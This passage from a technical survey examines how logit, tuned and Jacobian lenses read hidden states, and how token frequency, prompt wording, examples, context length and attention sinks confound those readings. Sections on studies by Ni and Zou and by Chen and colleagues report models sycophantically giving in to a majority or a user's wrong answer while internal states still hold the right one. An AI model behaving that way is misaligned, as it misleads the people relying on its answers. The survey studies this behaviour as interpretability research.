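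For example, let x be the strength of "France" in a state, either 0 or 1, and suppose that later layers add 6 to "Paris" whenever x is above 0.5. "Paris" rises by 6 when x goes from 0 to 1, so regression decodes "France" as "Paris". The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change in x at 0 or 1, which has no effect on "Paris" because x doesn't cross 0.5. The residual connection still carries "France" straight through, so the Jacobian decodes it as "France".

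This argument depends on how the states are distributed. If x followed a normal distribution, some of its values would fall near 0.5, where a nudge flips the switch. Stein's lemma shows that, for a smooth version of the switch, the average slope would then exactly equal the regression slope, so the Jacobian would decode "France" as "Paris" too. Ostrow and colleagues discuss an attempt to explain the Jacobian lens as an approximate regression in this way. They reject it because hidden states are far from normally distributed, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Nanda's distinction can therefore hold in real models, but it doesn't hold for Jacobians and regression in general.

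The Jacobian lens is also unreliable in some layers, and its readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues found that the directions it assigns to different tokens occupy only a small part of the available space at those depths, which limits how well its readings can distinguish one state from another. In the comments on *a global workspace in language models*, users who tried the lens on a Qwen model described early-layer words that seemed unrelated to the topic. Nanda and two collaborators fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and typos, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. They thought this might be because the model was weaker or because they had made a mistake.

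### Early guesses or base rates?

The pull towards the final output also complicates the claim that language models begin with a statistical guess. To test that claim, Gupta and colleagues counted tokens in English Wikipedia and divided each model's vocabulary into the ten most common tokens, the next 90, the next 900 and the rest. The ten most common make up about a quarter of the text. They gave the openings of Wikipedia passages to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and recorded the token that the tuned lens ranked highest at each layer.

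Over 75% of Pythia-6.9B's top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, and the other models showed a similar trend. Pythia's later layers replaced about 80% of those common tokens and nearly all of the first-layer top tokens outside the hundred most common.

Gupta and colleagues argue that early layers have gathered little context and cannot yet use stored facts, so their best strategy is to guess a common word. They expect training to produce this strategy. But language model training scores only the final output and does not directly reward a good guess at layer 1, whereas tuned lens training does. A lens that can extract nothing useful from a state does best by predicting base rates, which are the average of the model's final outputs. Even if "the" has a probability of only 5% in that average, it will be the top token every time as long as no other token has a higher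 probability. The high flip rate fits both explanations, since later layers would overturn a base-rate reading just as often as a guess by the model.

The researchers tested in two ways whether the tuned lens gives common tokens extra probability. First, they compared each token's average probability in the lens's readings with its average in the final output. The averages matched, and they concluded that the lens does not give common tokens extra probability. However, a lens that ignored the state and always returned the base rates would also pass this test.

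In the second, better test, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. A lens that relied purely on base rates, and could set each token's probability separately, should then give "the" about a thousandth of its usual weight. Instead, "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. This suggests that the states themselves favour "the", though the lens's constant could also be responsible. A tuned lens can't set each token's probability separately, because its constant moves the scores of all tokens at once. The other common tokens kept their full weight in training, and a constant that raises "a" and "of" may raise "the" as well if their rows are similar.

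Gupta and colleagues also point out that common tokens dominate only in the early layers, even though they trained the lens the same way at every layer. The base-rate explanation also predicts this pattern, because the lens would fall back on common tokens only in layers where it can extract little information.

Evidence from another model supports the base-rate explanation. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. When they removed the lens's constant vector, which is the same for every input, its readings became nearly identical to the logit lens's. The tuned lens's whole advantage at those depths came from that constant. The constant also reflects the text used to fit the lens, so a lens fitted on English should default to common English words.

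On balance, the experiments show that little about the next token can be decoded from the first layers except which words are common, but they do not show that the model is guessing. Fitting a lens that has only a constant and takes no input from the hidden state would help test this. If its top tokens matched those of the full tuned lens, there would be no need to assume that the model is guessing.

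### The Jacobian lens on GPT-2

Token frequency can also distort comparisons between lenses. In 2026, an amateur researcher used 60 prompts on GPT-2 small to compare how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's final predicted token at each layer. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands in the early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. On GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other, with a rank of 221 against the logit lens's 220.

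The logit lens scored well partly because it favoured common tokens. The fixed scores that GPT-2's final normalisation adds to every reading had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of each token's frequency. Without them, the logit lens's median rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910, and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The logit lens still did better than the Jacobian lens at every layer, but most of its apparent success at early layers came from this bias towards common words.

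In another variation, the researcher kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian lens's matrix. This version beat the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers, but the result was misleading. Over all 60 prompts, it produced only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries traced back to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. Since the right answer is often a common token, a lens that lists common tokens for every prompt can get a good average rank without decoding anything. Counting the different top tokens is a quick way to catch this.

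The results also depended on which text positions were included. The first few positions in a text often have unusually large states, which can dominate an average. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the original recipe leaves out the first 16 positions of each prompt. In the GPT-2 test, leaving out none, 16 or 32 positions gave average early-layer ranks of 8,320, 1,937 and 408, respectively. Even the best of these was far worse than the logit lens's. But on Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from leaving out early positions, so a recipe that works for one model may not suit another.

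The Jacobian lens also came last at predicting the next token on Sonnet 4.5, so the GPT-2 result counts less against it. It is more surprising that the lens did worse on GPT-2 at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which should be its strength. Too little data is probably not the reason. The researcher got similar results from fitting the lens on 30 sequences and on 150, and on Sonnet 4.5 as few as 10 were enough for it to beat the other lenses at finding intermediate steps.

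Still, this is a single study by a self-described beginner, and its larger model has only 355 million parameters. It also tested GPT-2, a model family on which the logit lens has worked unusually well. The test included no prompts chosen because they involve a known intermediate step that the model doesn't write out, and the Jacobian lens did best on prompts of that kind when it was applied to Claude.

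## How words and instructions in the prompt shape the reading

A lens with no bias of its own would still show words that the prompt put into the hidden state. Suppose a model's middle layers give "orange" as the top token, and a researcher wants to say that the model worked this out for itself. The prompt could have supplied the word in at least four ways, and a different change to the prompt tests for each:

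| Effect | How "orange" gets into the reading | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | The prompt contains "orange" | Replace it with "lemon". An echo changes to "lemon". |
| Association | The prompt contains a related word, such as "citrus" | Keep "citrus" but change the task so that oranges don't matter. An association stays. |
| Answer set | The prompt permits only a few answers, and "orange" is one of them | Change which permitted answer is right. A default stays on "orange". |
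| Instruction | The prompt tells the model to think about oranges | Mention oranges without the instruction. Whatever the instruction added disappears. |

The effects can occur together. An instruction to think about oranges, for instance, also contains the word.

### Echo and copying

The "plasma" example in *interpreting GPT* shows two ways a word in the prompt can affect the reading. At the first "plasma", which the text calls a state of matter, GPT-2 had just received the word as input, and later layers kept it unusually high in the ranking. At the end of the second "when people say", GPT-2 predicted "plasma" only in its last layers. The input there was "say", so attention must have brought "plasma" forward from earlier in the text.

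The token's late appearance doesn't show that the model did a long computation, because a very simple rule, to repeat whatever followed these words last time, gives the same answer. The correct prediction also doesn't show that the model knows anything about plasma. If we changed the first "plasma" to "lava", a model that was copying would predict "lava", even though the sentence doesn't describe lava.

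nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising words so that later positions can copy them. His own plots don't fully fit this. The pieces "G" and "PT" were poorly preserved where "GPT" first appeared, and three commas in one passage had very different ranks in later layers. How strongly a word echoes therefore depends on its context as well as on the word, and one can't correct for echo by subtracting a fixed amount.

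The safest way to exclude an echo is to look for a word that appears nowhere in the text.

### Association

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used words absent from the transcript to study what happens when a model gives in to a majority. In a typical item, the model must name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The answer is Madrid, and the word "Spain" never appears in the transcript. The model first answers alone, then answers again after three scripted participants all give the same wrong answer, such as "Rome". Ni and Zou read the hidden state just before the second answer, in a range of layers they had chosen in advance.

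The measure was how often "Spain" appeared among the top 100 tokens, minus the same figure for a control country unrelated to the discussion. When the model gave in and answered "Rome", the Jacobian lens gave a difference of 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. The logit lens gave at most 0.06 for the first three. So in three of the four models, Spain, the country behind the original answer, was still in the model's internal state when it answered differently.

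The subtraction removes any general tendency of the lens to favour country names, but not the effect of association. The transcript contains "Sagrada Familia" and the model's earlier answer, "Madrid", which are both associated with "Spain", and nothing associated with the control country. Ni and Zou tested part of this by replacing the earlier answer with "(answer submitted)". "Spain" still scored above the control in all four models, by 0.25 to 0.43, so the reading doesn't depend on "Madrid".

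The appearance of "Spain" may still depend on the name "Sagrada Familia". Identifying the building's country is the first step in answering the question, but the name could also bring up "Spain" in any other question. One could check by asking who designed the building, which doesn't require knowing the country. If "Spain" were just as prominent there, its presence in the original task would not show that the model was using it.

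Hiding the earlier answer also raised the share of questions on which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8% to 89%. Its scores of 0.85 and 0.43 therefore come from largely different sets of questions, so the drop between them doesn't measure how much "Madrid" contributed. Any control that changes a model's behaviour can cause this problem.

The wrong answer can itself suggest related words, as "Rome" suggests "Italy." As a baseline, Ni and Zou used transcripts in which all three participants agreed on Madrid, but one said it had "briefly considered" Rome. Models that gave in showed the country associated with the majority's answer more strongly than in this baseline. But the baseline mentions Rome once, while the majority asserts it three times, so repetition could explain some of the difference. A closer match would have all three participants mention Rome and reject it.

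A model's own output can supply associations too. In an example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, the prompt told a model to think of a specific sport without naming it, and the model wrote about "the heavy thud of a boot connecting with a sphere". At a middle layer, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 54%, while the logit lens showed punctuation fragments at about 0.1%. The sport's name appears in neither the prompt nor the output, so the reading isn't a repeat of a word already in the text. But many readers could guess the sport from the boot and the sphere. To show that the model had chosen the sport beforehand, one would have to find its name in the reading before the description began, or show that the same description doesn't produce the name when someone else has written it.

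### When the prompt limits the answers

A question restricts its answers even when it doesn't list them. In *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), a study of how irrelevant context misleads models, Llama 3's top token in earlier layers was "languages", which names the kind of answer required but would be a poor answer itself. In later layers, the top token was a particular language, such as "English" or "Japanese".

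With multiple-choice questions, readers can more easily mistake the expected kind of answer for the model's actual choice. Gupta and colleagues gave models four solved examples before each new question in four tasks: MMLU exam questions with options A to D, film-review sentiment, logical inference and paraphrase detection. They used the tuned lens to follow the average rank of each permitted answer across the layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the permitted answers rose to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the network, but which one ranked first became stable only in later layers. Until then, the readings tended to favor certain answers. On MMLU, the top option kept changing, with some preference for "A" in the middle layers. On sentiment, "positive" led on average until the last layer. Other models had similar biases, which were most extreme in GPT2-XL.

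An early "A" therefore doesn't show that the model has already answered the question. Suppose 100 questions have right answers spread evenly over the four letters, and the reading is "A" for every question from layer 12 and changes to the right letter at layer 24. On the 25 questions where "A" is right, both the first-correct layer and the settling layer are 12. On the other 75, both are 24. The model has solved none of the questions at layer 12, even though these measures make it look as if it solved some of them in half the depth. The reading at layer 12 is right 25% of the time, the same as guessing.

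An average over many questions can hide a default to one answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and calculated softmax over the four answer letters alone. The right answer's average probability stayed close to 25% up to layer 16 and then rose sharply. The lens could still have favored one letter in those early layers. If it had given "A" 100% on every question, the right answer would also have averaged 25%, provided that each letter was right equally often. Restricting softmax to the four letters also makes their probabilities add up to 100%, even if all four rank below ten thousand other tokens.

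Gupta and colleagues checked their account with an experiment that doesn't depend on any lens. They ran Pythia-6.9B on a sentiment question, saved the hidden state at the position just before the answer, and put it into the same layer of a run on an MMLU exam question. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D, but in a later layer it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The change came at about the depth where, according to the tuned lens, the four letters became the top four tokens in MMLU runs.

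This is good evidence that the state acquires the answer set at that depth. The remaining layers can still get the letters from the MMLU prompt after an early swap, but no longer do after a late one. It is weaker evidence for the paper's description of the later layers as reasoning between the options, because the experiment records only which set the answer came from.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a letter stands for an answer by swapping the labels of the right option and a wrong one, leaving the text of both in place. If helium was the right answer and had the letter D, it now had B, and the model's answer changed from D to B. They then replaced hidden states in the swapped run, one layer at a time, with those from the original run. This had almost no effect up to layer 16 but pushed the answer back towards D from layer 17. The letter had appeared in the lens's readings at the same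 depth, so in this case it did reflect the content of the options.

In another version of the prompt, the user stated a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)", and the researchers kept the questions where the model then agreed. Replacing states with those from a run without the opinion started to restore the right answer at around layer 12. For several layers, the state already contained something that would change the answer, while the lens's reading stayed close to chance for every letter. A prompt can therefore influence the answer before any permitted answer stands out in the reading.

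### False examples

The solved examples in a prompt define the permitted answers and show which answer goes with which kind of input, but their labels can be wrong. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used wrong labels to separate a model's reading of a text from its imitation of the examples. They gave 11 models up to 40 examples from 14 text-classification datasets. Every label was correct in one version, and in the other the labels were consistently swapped, so that favourable reviews might all be labelled "negative". They then applied the logit lens to a new text.

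A two-way answer counted as right when the correct label's probability was higher than that label's median over the dataset. This kept the model's default preference for one label from affecting the result, since a constant preference for "positive" also raises the median for "positive".

In the early layers, accuracy was similar with right and wrong examples in the prompt. It diverged at what the researchers called a critical layer, which fell between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, and at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B. After that point, accuracy kept rising with right examples but fell with wrong ones, so stopping early with wrong examples gave better answers than running the whole model. Removing all of GPT-J's layers after the 16th raised its average accuracy with wrong examples from 37% to 48%, and lowered it with right examples only from 66% to 64%.

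This effect is called overthinking, and it has been traced in part to attention heads in late layers that attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. Disabling five such heads in GPT-J closed an average of 39% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones, while disabling five random heads barely reduced it.

They first conjectured that the model represents the right answer internally but imitates the wrong one. A further control suggests a narrower reading. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on film reviews and gave wrong examples, the intermediate layers did no better than chance. The layers' earlier success had therefore depended on the ordinary meanings of the label words. A glowing review makes "positive" more likely whatever labels the examples use, so the middle layers might show an association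 between the review and the word, before the model has identified the task set by the prompt. If the examples consistently swap the labels, "negative" is arguably the right answer for a glowing review.

These models date from 2023 or earlier. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports the most detailed of the later tests. In an extreme case, all eight examples carried the label "cat" and the new item described a dog. Six models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, answered at most 12% of such items correctly. With a balanced mix of labels, they scored 51% to 86%.

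The logit lens on Llama-3.2-1B seemed to show the same pattern as in 2023. At layers 9 to 11, its predictions were right nearly 100% of the time with both sets of examples. Accuracy then fell to 0% by layer 14 with the all-cat examples and ended at 49% with the balanced ones. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and later layers override it.

The 100% score may not show that the middle layers hold the right answer, because a reading counted as right if "dog" scored higher than "cat", and every scored item described a dog. Layers that favoured "dog" for any description would also score 100%. Liu argues that a bias in the lens would affect both conditions equally. If so, the difference between the conditions would hold, but the 100% could still come from the bias. It is also odd that a model whose middle layers hold the right answer would score 49% when the examples were fair.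 Liu reversed the roles of "dog" and "cat" when testing the models' answers, which collapsed in the same way. Doing the same for the lens, with descriptions of cats, would settle the question.

In Liu's firmest result, the examples carried a mixture of five nonsense labels ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb"), and four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five and less than 0.2% on "dog". No single label dominated, so the models weren't just copying one word. They treated whatever words stood in the label position as the permitted answers.

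*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) also uses the logit lens. Its prompts contain examples that follow conflicting rules, and it reports that models resolve the conflict in the final layers. It scores each rule by the highest probability of any token that matches the rule's name or begins it. A token that begins the name can also begin many other words, so some of that probability may be unrelated to the rule.

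### Instructions and bare mentions

A prompt can influence a model indirectly through examples, or directly by telling it what to think about. In the copying experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, one prompt told Claude to think about citrus fruits while copying. When the prompt instead told Claude to evaluate 3² − 2, the Jacobian lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" over successive layers. Neither "nine" nor "seven" was in the prompt, so the model was doing more than repeating its input.

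In a larger test, Gurnee and colleagues told models to think about the target, told them to ignore it, or gave neither instruction. They counted a trial as positive if the target was the top token at any layer and any copied word. Almost no trials were positive with neither instruction. A substantial share were positive when models were told to think about the target, and this share was generally higher for larger models. The rate was in between when models were told to ignore the target.

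The baseline was near zero even though the copied sentence, the act of copying and the lens were the same in every condition, so none of these can have produced "orange". The baseline also rules out chance hits, which were a real possibility because the researchers searched many layers and positions. But unlike the other conditions, it lacks both the instruction and the words that name the target.

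An appendix separates the effect of an instruction from the effect of merely mentioning the target. In a fourth condition, the prompt named the target without any instruction. For both categories and sums, the target then appeared in the reading on most trials, and an explicit instruction to focus on it added only a little. When the prompt told the model not to think about the target, the target appeared about as often as when it was only mentioned. Most of the apparent obedience to "think about citrus fruits" could therefore be priming, the effect of having just read the words.

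The evidence that instructions have a real effect comes from the prompts that called the target irrelevant. In every model, the target appeared much less often with these prompts than with prompts that only mentioned it. Both kinds of prompt name the target, so the reading depends on what the prompt says about citrus fruits as well as on the fact that it mentions them.

A change in the expected topic could produce the same ordering, without the model holding a thought in mind on purpose. The Jacobian lens also picks up words that may come later, and later text is more likely to mention fruit after "concentrate on citrus fruits" and less likely to after "citrus fruits are irrelevant". In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda reports "moderate success" in reproducing the effect on Qwen 3.6 27B and says he has no good account of how it works.

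Computed results seem to behave differently from named topics. When the prompt named two topics, citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both could appear at the same copied word. At positions where words for one topic were among the top ten tokens, words for the other were too 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if the two were independent. When one task was a topic and the other a sum, the figure was 9%, against an expected 29%. Simple priming by two separate phrases doesn't explain why the answer to a sum would push out the fruit words.

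The paper's strictest design kept the passage the same and changed the question before it. One question asked Claude to predict the next word, and the other asked it to name a property of the text, as in "What part of speech do you think the next word will be?" On a passage that called for an adjective, Claude answered the first question with "unacceptable", and no token for "adjective" was among the top ten anywhere in the passage. Under the second question, such tokens were in the top ten at three positions. The researchers found similar differences for verb tense, dialect, register, grammatical number and tone.

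The passage is the same each time, so any difference in the reading must come from the question. But the questions aren't matched, because "part of speech" is associated with "adjective" and also limits the answers to a few grammatical terms. One test would be to ask the same question about a passage that calls for a verb. If the question then produced "verb", the reading would depend on the passage, and if it still produced "adjective", priming would be enough to explain it.

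When asked the first question, the model still chose an adjective, so it had used the property even though the reading showed no sign of the label.

Conversely, an instruction can change the lens reading while the model's representation of the text hardly changes. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. "Python" rose by several standard deviations in the lens. They also built a probe for Python code from the difference between the model's states on real Python and on other code, after removing the directions that the lens reads. The instruction hardly moved this probe, although real examples of the imagined properties moved such probes by three to six standard deviations. The lens reading might just echo the word "Python" in the instruction. A prompt that mentioned Python without asking the model to imagine anything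 would test that.

### Building matched prompts

All these tests compare two prompts, so they work only as well as the prompts match. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, studied how to match them, using a method that subtracts one prompt's hidden state from the other's before decoding:

difference in scores = W_U (h_A − h_B)

In the toy model, the rows are (2, 0) for "Paris", (1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 2) for "the". Suppose one prompt gives the state (3, 7) and its partner gives (1, 7). "The" has the highest score in both. Subtracting the second state from the first gives (2, 0), which scores 4 for "Paris", 2 for "Rome" and 0 for "the". The subtraction cancels whatever the prompts share, including any constant that the final normalisation adds.

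Tuomi's main example, on the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2, compares "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was". Both prompts give function words such as "not" and "more" in the middle layers, but the difference between their states gives "delicious" and "flavor". Small mismatches between the prompts can spoil this result. When Tuomi wrote the second prompt with a lower-case "the", the highest-ranked food word at layer 20 dropped from rank 3 to rank 12, counting from 0. The first token's state is about twenty times larger than the others, so any difference there outweighs the one under study. Starting both prompts with the same few words, such as "My grandmother said that", avoids this problem.

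The two prompts should also end in the same token. Tuomi compared reading a novel with watching a lecture, in sentences that ended by calling the activity "boring" or "dull". When both prompts ended in the same word, the difference gave "literary" on one side and "lectures" on the other. When one ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", the difference gave word endings such as "ers" and "ly" until the last few layers, although the two words mean nearly the same thing.

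Whether two compared prompts should predict the same next token depends on the research question. At "Japan", the prompts "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan" both predict "is". The difference between them at that token gave words for places on one side and words for money on the other, which shows information the model holds for later. At the next token, "is", the predictions differ, and the difference gave the answers, "Tokyo" and "yen".

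Even a well-matched pair can differ in more than one way, as "hot dog" and "cold dog" differ both in temperature and in whether they mean food. Tuomi therefore also compares "hot dog" with "angry dog", "small dog" and "pet dog" and averages the differences, which leaves mainly what all the comparisons have in common. Such a pair shows which words in the prompt caused a reading, but not whether the model uses the result. "Delicious", for example, could be a mere association with "hot dog". Tuomi also selected the published cases from several hundred. In five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the same distinction produced almost entirely different words, with an average overlap of 8% among the top ten, so an exact word is a poor basis for a theory.

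Paraphrasing a prompt shows whether a result depends on its wording. In one task, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 silently count the characters in a line. The share of top-ranked numbers that were correct ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the prompt phrased the instruction, so testing only one phrasing could have been misleading. Chen and colleagues reworded the user's opinion to describe the wrong answer without using any of its words. Largely the same attention heads carried the opinion, so they were not simply repeating the user's words. Different heads were responsible when the user only asked "Are you sure?", which shows that what looks like one behaviour can have two mechanisms.

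Swapped labels work best when the labels have no meaning of their own, because a model can treat D as B much more easily than it can treat "positive" as "negative". *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight examples with systematically reversed labels in eight classification tasks. Average accuracy fell to 52.8%, from 79.3% with correct labels, but the model never applied the reversed meanings correctly. If a reading stays on "positive" after such a swap, it may reflect the true sentiment of the text, or the model may have failed to adopt the new labels. Before interpreting the reading, one should check that the model's answers follow the swap.

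## How context length and position change the apparent depth of a prediction

The prompts compared so far mostly differ by a few words, but prompts can also differ in length and in where the useful sentence appears. Suppose a text states that "the secret code of the river is 4821" and then asks for the code. If the text is one sentence long, the code might settle at layer 7 of a 12-layer model. If the same sentence appears in the middle of several pages, the code might settle at layer 10. Adding text changes at least five things at once, and each can move the first-correct or settling layer even if the model finds the answer in the same way. The later layer therefore doesn't prove that the longer text required more computation to find the code.

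### What changes when a context grows

A longer text usually contains more distractors, which are passages that look relevant but don't give the answer. Suppose the right answer starts 3 points behind a rival and gains half a point on it at every layer. It takes the lead at layer 7 and finishes 3 points ahead. If a distractor mentions the rival and gives it one extra point at the start, the right answer takes the lead at layer 9 and finishes 2 points ahead. The settling layer is two layers later, even though each layer adds the same half point in both cases.

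The final probability of the right answer also falls, from 95% to 88% if these are the only two candidates. An answer with a narrow final lead tends to become the top prediction in a late layer, whatever made the lead narrow.

The distance between the relevant passage and the question can grow too, and attention then has to pick the passage out from among more tokens. An attention head gives each earlier token a score s and divides its attention by softmax:

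share of the evidence = e^(s of the evidence) / (sum of e^s over all tokens)

If the evidence is one token with a score of 6, and a thousand unrelated tokens have scores of −2, an attention head gives the evidence 75% of its attention. Adding ten near copies of the evidence with scores of 5 reduces that to 20%. The head then adds less of the answer to the hidden state, so the answer becomes the top prediction at a later layer.

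In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) found this pattern in five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using codes like the river's. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at least 96% of the time when the surrounding text was neutral, but only 11% to 21% of the time when that text was made up of statements in the same form as the evidence. Most of the drop came from statements that gave the river a different code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the attention left on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' loss, while length explained 2% to 8%. Liu did not intervene on attention, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that much of the apparent effect of length comes from competing statements.

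Positional encoding, the way a model keeps track of word order, can affect a reading more directly. GPT-2 learns a vector for each position and adds it to the starting vector of the token there. The lens decodes a sum that includes this position vector, so the same word can get different readings at positions 50 and 900 before the model has processed any context. Many newer models instead rotate the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that depends on position. This doesn't change the starting vector, but it does change how strongly distant tokens attend to each other.

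Finally, the average depth may change because the model answers a different set of questions correctly. Suppose predictions for 50 easy questions settle at layer 6 and predictions for 50 hard ones settle at layer 10. With a short text, the model answers them all correctly, and the average over correct answers is layer 8. With a long text, it answers only the 50 easy questions and 10 of the hard ones correctly, and the average falls to 6.7. Predictions seem to need fewer layers with the longer text, although none of them settles earlier.

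In Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that one-token answers to factual questions first became the top prediction around layer 15 on average, while the first token of a longer answer did so around layer 25. A long context can therefore shift the average depth by several layers if it changes the mix of one-token and longer answers. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) raises a similar objection to studies that infer a model's positional bias from its task scores, because task difficulty and context length also affect those scores.

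### Attention sinks

The first token of a prompt receives a large share of the attention from many attention heads, even when it is irrelevant, and is called an attention sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) studies sinks together with massive activations, which are extremely large numbers in the hidden states of a few tokens. In one language model, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) measured a value of 17,536 in the first token's state at layer 8. In a version of that model with gated attention, the largest value was 378.

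According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the first token's state grows abruptly at one layer and from then on points in almost the same direction for every input. The final normalisation removes the state's size, so from that layer on, a lens should give nearly the same reading at the first token for any text.

Papers disagree about what causes the sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave the first token no attention until the massive activation appeared, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* treats the sink as a consequence of the activation. But *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that the sinks remained when a different normalisation suppressed the massive activations.

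Sinks can distort a comparison between short and long prompts. Suppose the reading at the first position always settles at layer 2 and the reading everywhere else at layer 20. Averaged over all positions, the settling layer is 18.2 in a ten-token prompt and 19.98 in a thousand-token prompt. Leaving the first position out of the average removes the difference. This is still necessary with a Jacobian lens fitted without the first 16 positions, as in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), because the prompts read afterwards still have a first token. Sinks can also affect comparisons between prompts that put the evidence in different places. If the evidence comes first, one of its tokens may become the sink, so every version should begin with the same few words.

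The Jacobian lens has a further problem with long prompts because its default fit uses texts of 128 tokens, so its average includes no effects over longer distances. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that a small share of position pairs in Qwen3-8B accounted for most of the effect that earlier hidden states had on final ones. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or its close neighbours, and others linked a few influential positions to many later ones. Whether the lens can decode content that the model will need thousands of tokens later is an open question.

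### The inverted U in GPT-2

In the best-known test of how position affects accuracy, *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the relevant passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages, it answered 56.1% correctly, more than when the relevant passage came tenth.

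Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, applied the logit lens to GPT-2 on this task. Kongmanee used the original procedure and data, varied the number of documents and the position of the relevant one, and repeated the experiment in ten independent runs. GPT-2 was most accurate when the relevant document came at the beginning or the end. The gap between the first-correct layer and the settling layer followed nearly the opposite pattern, an inverted U, and was largest when the relevant document was in the middle and smallest when it was at either end. The right token typically first reached the top rank in the middle or later layers. When the relevant document was in the middle of a long context, the token reached the top rank about as early as in the other conditions but took many more layers to settle.

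Kongmanee concludes that the model needs more refinement when the relevant information is in the middle of the context, and that the gap helps show which layers are essential for the output. This appears to be the only lens study from 2025 or 2026 that varies context length and the position of the evidence in this way, so conclusions about these effects depend heavily on it.

GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens, which is too few for even the shortest setting in *Lost in the Middle*, where prompts with 10 documents averaged between 1,476 and 1,750 tokens, depending on the tokenizer. With the tokenizer that produced the fewest tokens, a prompt with one document averaged 156 tokens and each further document added about 147, so GPT-2 has room for about six documents. The text of Kongmanee's paper doesn't give the number of documents or the context lengths. If there were six, the "middle" was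 only a few hundred tokens from either end.

A more serious problem would arise if the prompts had been longer and had been truncated. Cutting out the middle would remove the evidence where accuracy dipped. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) warns that studies that shorten contexts this way mostly measure the loss of evidence. When the researchers removed only distractors, Claude Haiku's score on BABILong, a long-context benchmark, rose from 0.196 to 0.279 with a quarter of the text left. Nothing in Kongmanee's paper suggests that the prompts were cut, but knowing their lengths would settle whether they were.

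The paper's text doesn't give accuracy figures either. GPT-2 has at most 1.5 billion parameters and wasn't trained to follow instructions. MPT-30B-Instruct, which is about twenty times larger and was trained to follow them, answered 52% to 56% of the questions correctly when given 20 documents. GPT-2 probably answered far fewer correctly, and the gap exists only for prompts where the right token ends up ranked first. If only eight mid-context answers were right, two prompts with gaps four layers longer than usual would raise the average by one layer.

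The ten runs don't remove this doubt. GPT-2 produces the same hidden states every time it processes the same prompt, so the runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the choice of questions or the order of the documents. The confidence intervals cover that variation but not a bias that all ten runs share.

GPT-2's accuracy curve is also surprising for such a small model. Liu and colleagues found the U shape in Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, but the 7-billion version only did better when the evidence came late. They suspect that earlier researchers saw no advantage for the beginning of a text because those researchers used models with under a billion parameters. Kongmanee's example readings come from the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers.

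The closest independent evidence partly supports Kongmanee. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify which of 30 documents contained the answer, using the state at the prompt's last token. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and a Gemma model, the probes needed more layers when the document was in the middle of the context. In tests with up to 50 documents, a later peak in probe accuracy was also associated with fewer right answers. However, the probes only identified the answer's location, not the answer itself. If a model locates a mid-context document in a later layer, the right answer should also first appear in a later layer, but in Kongmanee's experiment it didn't. GPT-2 may work differently, or some of its early right answers may have come from somewhere other than the document.

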